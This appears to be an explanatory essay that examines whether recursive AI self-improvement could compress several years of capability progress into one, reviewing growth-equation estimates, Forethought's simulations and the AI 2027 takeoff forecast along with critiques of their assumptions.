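# Whether recursive AI improvement can produce rapid capability jumps

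## What recursive AI improvement is and what counts as a jump

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do some or all of the work of making better AI systems, which then do that work better. AI companies already use their own models to write code and run experiments, so part of the process is under way. It is unclear how much this can speed up progress, and whether several years of progress could happen in one if AI did most AI research.

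The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called its outcome an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any period in which recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating AI progress.

AI improvement is recursive only when a gain also improves the mechanism that produces the gains. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, call this mechanism the "improver" and distinguish it from the thing that gets better. The improver proposes, tests and selects changes to that thing. A model that gets better at web design every month under a fixed training procedure is not improving recursively, because the procedure stays the same. The improvement would be recursive if, for instance, the new model planned better training experiments than the old one did.

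### The inputs to AI progress

Developers make better models by using more computing power ("compute"), better data or better algorithms, and researchers have to find the data and algorithms. Developers use training compute to produce the final model, experiment compute to test ideas before committing to a final run, and inference compute to run the finished model for customers or their own staff. If AI systems become the researchers, they will run on inference compute.

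Experiments take a larger share of AI developers' compute than outsiders tend to assume. According to press reports collected by the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research in 2024, with the research spending spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments, so the training figure includes much more than final runs. Epoch AI found the same pattern at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. One reason it gives is that an algorithm that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and checking whether it scales takes a lot of compute.

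### Effective compute

More chips and better software both raise capability, so researchers combine them in one number called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company trains its next model on three times as many chips for the same number of weeks, and its new software needs only half the compute to reach a given result. Training compute has tripled and efficiency has doubled, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6. With the old software, the company would have needed six times the old compute to get the same model.

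*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, bases a definition on that comparison. The definition is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using algorithms from the earlier date, if it had about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

The term "algorithms" here also covers better data, which may account for most of the gain. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The multiplication is also only an approximation because some innovations help more at larger scale, so an efficiency figure holds only for a stated amount of compute. In one experiment cited in the essay, the Transformer,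 the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

### Progress multiplier and labour uplift

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than without it. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful work. The two differ when progress depends on several inputs, and labour uplift is usually much larger.

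METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. Prompted by this estimate, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster software must improve to produce such a doubling. If AI doubles the growth rate of effective compute while training compute grows as before, software has to supply the whole increase. It must then improve three times as fast as before if it had supplied half of the earlier growth, or two and a half times as fast if it had supplied two-thirds. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

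Software progress needs both labour and experiment compute. In the simplest economic model, a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, research output is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays fixed, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so progressing two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses, with wide uncertainty, that a company several months into such a period would need about ten times the labour.

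Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates research progress from code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, useful output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. With labour weighted at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, research as a whole runs about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if the added code is wordier or barely useful, which Kwa thinks plausible.

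On Kwa's weights, doubling research output needs an uplift of only about 3.5. This is below Cotra's range, mostly because her range is for doubling the growth of capability, which comes partly from bigger training runs that better researchers do not speed up.

### The feedback loops

AI can feed back into its own development in more than one way. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the following feedback loops and gives estimates that the group calls very rough. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

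| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improving algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Designing better chips and chipmaking equipment | Many months to change factories and print new chips | About 6 |
| Chip production | Building and running more chip factories, with robots | Years to build a factory | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

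The software loop could be the fastest because it doesn't depend on manufacturing. A company can use a better training method on chips it already owns, and some improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model, take far less than three months. Forethought also expects AI to take over this work first, because AI companies can generate the necessary data and have direct access to their own workflows, whereas much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from master to apprentice in other firms. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

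A closed loop doesn't necessarily produce an intelligence explosion. Progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, but it then slows again unless each doubling of research input more than doubles the output. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of meeting that condition by itself and the chip production loop about 80%. If the software loop, which is the fastest but least certain, fell short, the slower loops could still produce an intelligence explosion, at first over years.

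### What counts as a jump

A capability jump means making several years' worth of progress, measured at the earlier pace, within about a year or less. The definition concerns speed, so a smooth curve can meet it. Forethought, relying on an earlier Epoch estimate for chips and software together, puts past growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold over three years. To fit that thousandfold gain into one year, effective compute would have to double roughly every five weeks instead of every sixteen.

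METR's pilot survey asked how likely a speed-up of this size was, with some two-year period before 2029 seeing as much growth in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. Both groups were tiny, and they answered in 2025, before most of the evidence on AI-assisted research existed.

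Predicting a discontinuity is a stronger claim than predicting a jump, because a discontinuity requires capability to move from one level to a much higher one with almost nothing in between. This might happen if a single discovery made a whole class of problems easy. Evidence for fast growth is not evidence for a discontinuity, and someone can reject discontinuities and still expect a jump.

A large gap between one released model and the next is weaker evidence than either, because companies choose what to release and when. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in about two months with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Later progress shows whether such a gap reflects faster research. Progress returns to its old rate if the company put a backlog of ideas into one model, but stays faster if research itself has sped up.

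Recent data allow both readings. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once. This is conjecture, but it fits a public remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about the model released at the time. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another commenter redrew Anthropic's capability scores and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits them well, though with so few models on the chart, the step and the slope are hard to tell apart.

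### Measures of capability

All of this assumes that progress can be measured. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks and runs the models on the same set. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, however long the model takes. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

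*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. This matters for the loop because research includes choosing what to investigate, and a horizon based mainly on tasks with checkable answers gives little information about how well models do that.

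The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean "15% better" than 130. Individual scores are also uncertain, and GPT-4's 126 could be anything from 115 to 133. Epoch AI examined four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, which was based on a coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools.

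Prediction loss is the most exact of the three. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next in a text it had not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers.

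Its main weakness is that it covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The omission is large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The Epoch index rose from 126 to 152 over the same period. In 2026 the mismatch reversed, and OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while the index did not. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, the fragments of text they write on the way to an answer.

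No scale, then, defines "twice as intelligent". Time horizons have a true zero and can double, but the doubling is in task length, and each one adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined. Loss has an exact unit but no known conversion to useful work. Measuring progress in years at the earlier pace only partly avoids the problem. Nobody has observed the old pace reaching the new levels, so a claim that three years of progress came in one requires extending the old trend past its data. The result depends on the scale used, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another.

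### The main positions

Some expect recursive improvement to accelerate itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Others expect diminishing returns to slow the process, because each further improvement takes more research than the last. Still others think reliability and adoption set the pace, since a system that can do a job in a demonstration may take years to become dependable enough to use unsupervised.

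## The case that AI research can accelerate itself

People who expect AI research to accelerate itself usually start from I. J. Good. He predicted an "explosion" of this kind in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report on early learning machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that later writers quote:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
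2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the machine is a better designer than people are. Step 3 follows if people designed the machine, because a better designer should be able to improve on what they made.

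Step 4 needs more support, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less, and Good gave no reason why it wouldn't. The nearest he came was a reply to a critic who saw no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people can make human brains more cheaply in the usual way. Good answered that a machine costing twice as much as a human-level one would probably be ultraintelligent, but he had no measurements to support this. An earlier version of the argument, in Good (1962), is closer to how researchers now model the problem. It proposed teaching a machine its own construction and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one.

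### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument for an intelligence explosion so that an opponent has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, ban or lack of motivation stops capable systems from building their successors. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation or active prevention is the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

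Getting from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Copying a brain neuron by neuron might produce a human-level system with no obvious way to improve it, since making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it more intelligent. But if the first AI comes from a learning algorithm, developers can improve the algorithm and train for longer. Today's AI systems are built this way, so the premise that AI will lead to AI+ looks safer now than it did in 2010.

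The argument that AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) leads to AI++ (AI far more intelligent than humans) is an induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some ratio δ. If every system can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, intelligence eventually passes any given level. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

Chalmers calls this condition the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain produces a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Improvement then never stops, but the total gain is only about 21%.

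Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only as far as superintelligence. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. He also argues that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce very different designs. For example, Alan Turing could design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that a better designer can matter a great deal at one step, but it is weak evidence about later steps, when the remaining problems are harder as well as the designer being better.

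Chalmers concedes that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. So he also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes that having more of some capacity G, such as programming ability, makes a system proportionately better at building systems with G. It also assumes that some other capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning, increases with G. If both assumptions hold and nothing intervenes, both capacities explode.

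### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on speed

Chalmers allows decades for each step after the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to say more about speed in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

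Bostrom expected that around human level, AI would get no harder to improve and might get easier. A single missing insight might be enough to make the rest of a system work, the new system could read the whole internet, and its owners could buy it more hardware. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence was more likely to take between minutes and years than decades.

*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, casts doubt on whether a system would reach the crossover so soon. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of their time, so the feedback is tiny until Google's products do most of its work. A comment below the guide adds that developers would probably use up the easy gains on the way to human level. That prediction has held up well, since developers trained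 their models on much of the internet and on enormous numbers of chips long before those models could do research alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked a similar question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He calls the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much new thinking ability a system gets by using its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and because this was above 1, the reaction grew. It doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same ratio and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the return determines whether growth sustains itself, but the speed also depends on how long each round takes.

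Yudkowsky writes that if returns were well below 1, millions of artificial geniuses would achieve little more than a single one. If returns were slightly above 1, AI progress would resemble an economy that speeds up gradually. He roughly attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he debated the matter online in 2008. Yudkowsky himself expects returns far above 1, mainly because human progress so far has come from brains of nearly fixed design. People have reinvested their discoveries in tools and institutions, but they have never used them to make their brains larger or faster, which an AI could do.

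The historical evidence Yudkowsky cites is mixed. In chess, giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. Better programs raised ratings much more. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. In human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain were exponentially harder. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

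He warns against picking one such curve and projecting it onto AI. He would rather model what causes the improvement. The rate at which chips improve depends on the ability of the engineers working on them, so faster engineers should make chips improve faster.

These arguments all assume that a gain in intelligence yields at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Chalmers's thesis, Bostrom's non-rising recalcitrance and Yudkowsky's return above 1 are different ways of stating this assumption. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects it, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, partly because exponential gains in hardware have often brought only linear gains in performance. None of the earlier writers could settle the question, because they had no unit for measuring either intelligence or the ability to design it.

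### The growth equation

Economists' models of research supply a unit by replacing intelligence with software efficiency, written A. In the simplest case, A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. The standard equation for how A grows is:

dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant that sets the initial speed. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers produce 2^0.6, or about 1.5 times, as much progress, because some of them do the same work or wait for one another. The exponent β captures the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A to get the growth rate:

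growth rate of A = k L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Human-led research therefore slows unless the workforce keeps growing.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

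Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This condition is a testable form of the proportionality thesis. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, then after software efficiency doubles once, the larger AI workforce produces 1.52 times as much, but further progress is 1.23 times as hard. Growth is therefore 1.23 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 81% as long. The table repeats this calculation for other values of β, with λ still at 0.6 and a first doubling of six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

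| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings take | The eleventh takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 81% | 28 months | 3 weeks |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 45 months | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 100 months | 17 months |

When r is only slightly above 1, acceleration is slow. At r = 1.2, software becomes 4.2 times as efficient in the first year, which an observer could hardly distinguish from the 4-fold gain expected without acceleration. Even at r = 2, the first-year gain is only 4.8-fold. The speed-up compounds, however. Taken literally, the doubling times at r = 1.2 add up to seven and a half years, after which efficiency would be infinite, but physical limits would stop the process before then.

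How quickly growth accelerates also depends on λ. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last if researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), but 97% as long if λ is 0.3. So an estimate of r above 1 doesn't by itself imply a capability jump. For a jump within a year, either r has to be well above 1 or the first doubling has to be short.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, because the equation also describes human research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, L^λ A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

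Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their best data come from Epoch AI's study of image recognition between 2012 and 2022, which used the number of researchers in the field as the measure of labour. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, Epoch AI's central estimates were:

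- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimization
- 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems

Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt".

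These figures don't cover language models, though a preliminary Epoch AI analysis suggested that r is at least as high for them as for image recognition. Headcount is also a crude measure of research effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse as the field grew.

Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate, because the figures leave out new capabilities, as well as methods that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Accounting for each omission could raise the estimate by up to a factor of two, so their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. Davidson had found higher values for computer hardware, about 7 in general and about 5 for graphics chips.

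But all of this progress took place while computing power was growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments and try algorithms at scales nobody had reached. A software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They think acceleration is more likely than not to follow full automation, but their range includes values on both sides of 1, the threshold for acceleration, so the question remains open.

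Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a single median by adjusting the image-recognition figure step by step.

| Step | Estimate of r after it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve finished models | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
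| No larger scales of hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Developers use up more of the easy gains by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it exceeds 1. Only the first number in the table is a direct measurement of r. Some of the adjustments draw on data, such as the drop from 3 to 1.7, which uses an OpenAI study that held performance fixed and found efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of every nine. Others are closer to guesses. Because most of the adjustments are multiplied together, a moderate error in any one could move the result from one side of 1 to the other.

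### How many years of progress could fit into one

The simulation in the same paper starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, but no more chips. The simulated company also never pauses for people to check that the work is safe or legal.

Forethought first estimated how much faster software would improve at that moment. Using the equal-weight Cobb–Douglas function described earlier, it found that thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by √30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers who were surveyed estimated that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Their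 average was 5, which means about 10 for software if software supplies half of all progress. Forethought used a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

Software can't improve forever, so Forethought then estimated an upper limit on its improvement. It assumes that training the first such AI takes about 10^28 operations. By one estimate, a human brain performs 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. If AI could learn as efficiently as a person, training would need about 10,000 times less compute, though the factor could be anywhere from 100 to a million. AI might also learn more efficiently than people, who live too short a time to use their brains fully, study irrelevant things and can't copy what they know directly into one another's heads. Forethought guesses that this leaves room for a further 4 to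 10 orders of magnitude of improvement.

Software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in total, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of tenfold a year. Forethought calls this its most uncertain input. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

Running the model many times with different values gave these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
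|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to ChatGPT. The simulation measures combined progress from chips and software but lets only software improve, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress. Progress would be faster if companies also kept adding chips. Allowing for the time it takes to train new models made almost no difference. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years, and the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%. However, Forethought also used more favourable values of r and a more distant limit to software progress in that version.

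At Forethought's median values, the jump comes mostly from the fast start. Software initially improves eight times as fast, which makes AI progress as a whole four times as fast, so holding that speed for a year gives four years of progress. Acceleration adds little because experiment compute is fixed, which makes the effective value of λ only 0.3. At r = 1.2, the second doubling therefore takes 97% as long as the first. Progress begins to slow about a sixth of the way to the limit, when r drops below 1. To fit three years of progress into one, r mainly has to be high enough to keep the initial speed from fading too soon. Fitting ten years into one usually requires substantial acceleration and a distant limit, so Forethought thinks it is much less likely.

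Progress could therefore be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r at about 0.7, no duplicated effort and a first doubling of one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from chips and software combined. To rule out a capability jump, a skeptic would have to argue both that the loop doesn't accelerate and that the initial speed-up is small.

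### Efficiency and intelligence

The main weakness of the growth equation is that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Good's argument was about better designers, but in the equation's simplest reading, the company only gets more copies of the same designer. If the next advance needs an idea that none of those copies could have, doubling their number won't help.

Defenders of the model reply by widening the definition of A. Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling of A if it speeds up AI research as much as having twice as many copies would. A developer whose training method becomes twice as efficient can use the gain to train a more capable model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this speeds up research as much as about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought uses 2. Under this definition, A resembles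 Chalmers's capacity G. It stands for how much research a given stock of chips can do, and the mathematics is the same whether or not that counts as intelligence.

The reply is reasonable. Eth and Davidson point out that most of the growth in AI's economic value has come from systems doing new things rather than from old abilities getting cheaper. A measure that ignored new abilities would miss most of that growth.

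But the result depends heavily on this conversion. Without the factor of 2, Forethought's median for r falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and the loop slows down. In an appendix, Forethought estimates r using only the efficiency of running models, gets between 1 and 2, and concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. This estimate leaves out the last three reductions in the table of adjustments, for fixed chips and used-up ideas, which lowered the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Reducing the appendix's range in the same proportion gives 0.3 to 0.6.

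On Forethought's own central estimates, the feedback loop accelerates only if automated researchers become better as well as more numerous. Recent models have become more capable as well as cheaper to run, which supports the case for acceleration. It is much less certain how much these capability gains speed up research, because the estimates come from small experiments and studies of human workers, not from AI systems doing AI research.

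## How scenario forecasts derive very fast progress

A scenario forecast names the AI systems that might come next and estimates how long it would take to get from each to the next, whereas Forethought's simulation treats software progress as a single quantity that grows according to an equation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that can do all its coding. In the ending where developers race one another, it has superintelligence by December.

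Two supporting papers contain the reasoning behind these dates. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when AI will automate coding, and *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the route into four milestones:

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding of AI research as well as the company's best coder. On 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 of them for every human researcher, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast. People still choose the experiments.
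- A **superhuman AI researcher** meets the same standard for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is further ahead of the company's best researcher than that person is of the median one. The gap is twice as large, counted in doublings of the value of their work.
- An **artificial superintelligence** has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

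For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would take without help from AI, with a fixed staff and stock of chips. They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, which covers only software progress. The times in the table are medians.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next | Calendar time to the next | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
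| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | December 2027 |

In the simulation, the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher takes 19 years of human work. At a constant multiplier of 25, that work would take 19/25 = 0.76 years, and at a constant 250 it would take 0.076 years. The simulated multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds. It averages about 64, so the step takes about 19/64 = 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

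The same calculation for the first step divides four years by an average multiplier of about 10, which gives 0.4 years. The median is slightly lower, at 0.3 years, because Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.

The human-only times add up to 118 years of work, which AI does in about one year in the forecast. That work would produce less progress than 118 years at the recent pace, because recent progress also came from adding chips and hiring researchers, and the human-only estimates exclude both. A fixed team on fixed chips would slow down as the easy ideas ran out, which is why the last step would take it 95 years.

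Most of the compression comes from the rise in the multiplier. If it stayed at 5, the 118 years would take 24 years. If it rose to 25 and stopped, they would take about five. So the forecast of superintelligence within a year depends on AI becoming far better at research than any person, and on that ability making research far faster.

### Where the numbers come from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is a product of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding gets about 100 times faster, while waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take about as long as before. They then guess how much fast coding would help indirectly:

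- putting all the chips on the most urgent project would speed up research 1.5 to 3 times
- redesigning experiments to be smaller would add a factor of 1.2 to 2
- catching bugs and stopping failed runs early would add another 1.2 to 2
- running more elaborate experiments would add 1.1 to 1.5

The product is 5.8 after a small deduction for the blind spots that copies of one AI share. The forecasters settle on 5 and call it "just a guess".

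Extending this method to the superhuman AI researcher gave a multiplier of 417. The forecasters rejected that figure because it felt too high, and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24.

The first method starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips. Each then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, and informal polls of researchers suggested that this would cut their progress per hour to about 22%, leaving a speed-up of 7. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies the speed-up by 3, and making them all as good as the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. A loss of diversity roughly halves the result. The second method starts from the five-person survey that Forethought also used, which implies a software speed-up of about 10, and multiplies it by the same 2.5.

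The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks because both contain the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from eight of the forecasters' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best instead of the median, and their median answer was 6.25. Their median answer for research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, was 3.25.

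The factor of 3.25 also produces the multiplier of 250. A superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which multiplied by 25 gives 250. A further factor of 8 gives 2,000. The eight friends were comparing people they knew, and nobody has observed a researcher two gaps above the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the range probably extends beyond the best humans, since they see no sharp drop in returns near the top of human ability. They also use this in their reply to the objection, based on Amdahl's law, that steps AI can't speed up will hold back the rest, because choosing better experiments gets more out of every step.

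The human-only times are no more certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first at four years by imagining what a superhuman coder might lack. It might need only new training exercises, which would take people about two years to build, or it might need more compute or a scientific advance, which would take about five years.

The 19 years come from a formula for diminishing returns. Suppose the field has done 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matches a median researcher, and people would need 5 more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher. Total research has then grown by half, from 10 to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total research has to grow by half two more times, from 15 to 33.75, which takes about 19 years. If people needed 10 more years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60 years, and at an average multiplier of 64 the step would take 11 months instead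 of less than four. Such uncertainty accumulates, and by the last step the 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

These numbers come from judgement and opinion, not from measurements of AI doing research. The 5 and the 4 years are guesses. The 25 rests on surveys of people's opinions about imaginary situations. The 250, the 2,000, the 19 years and the 95 years are extrapolated from those opinions and guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, whom they also consulted, expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second.

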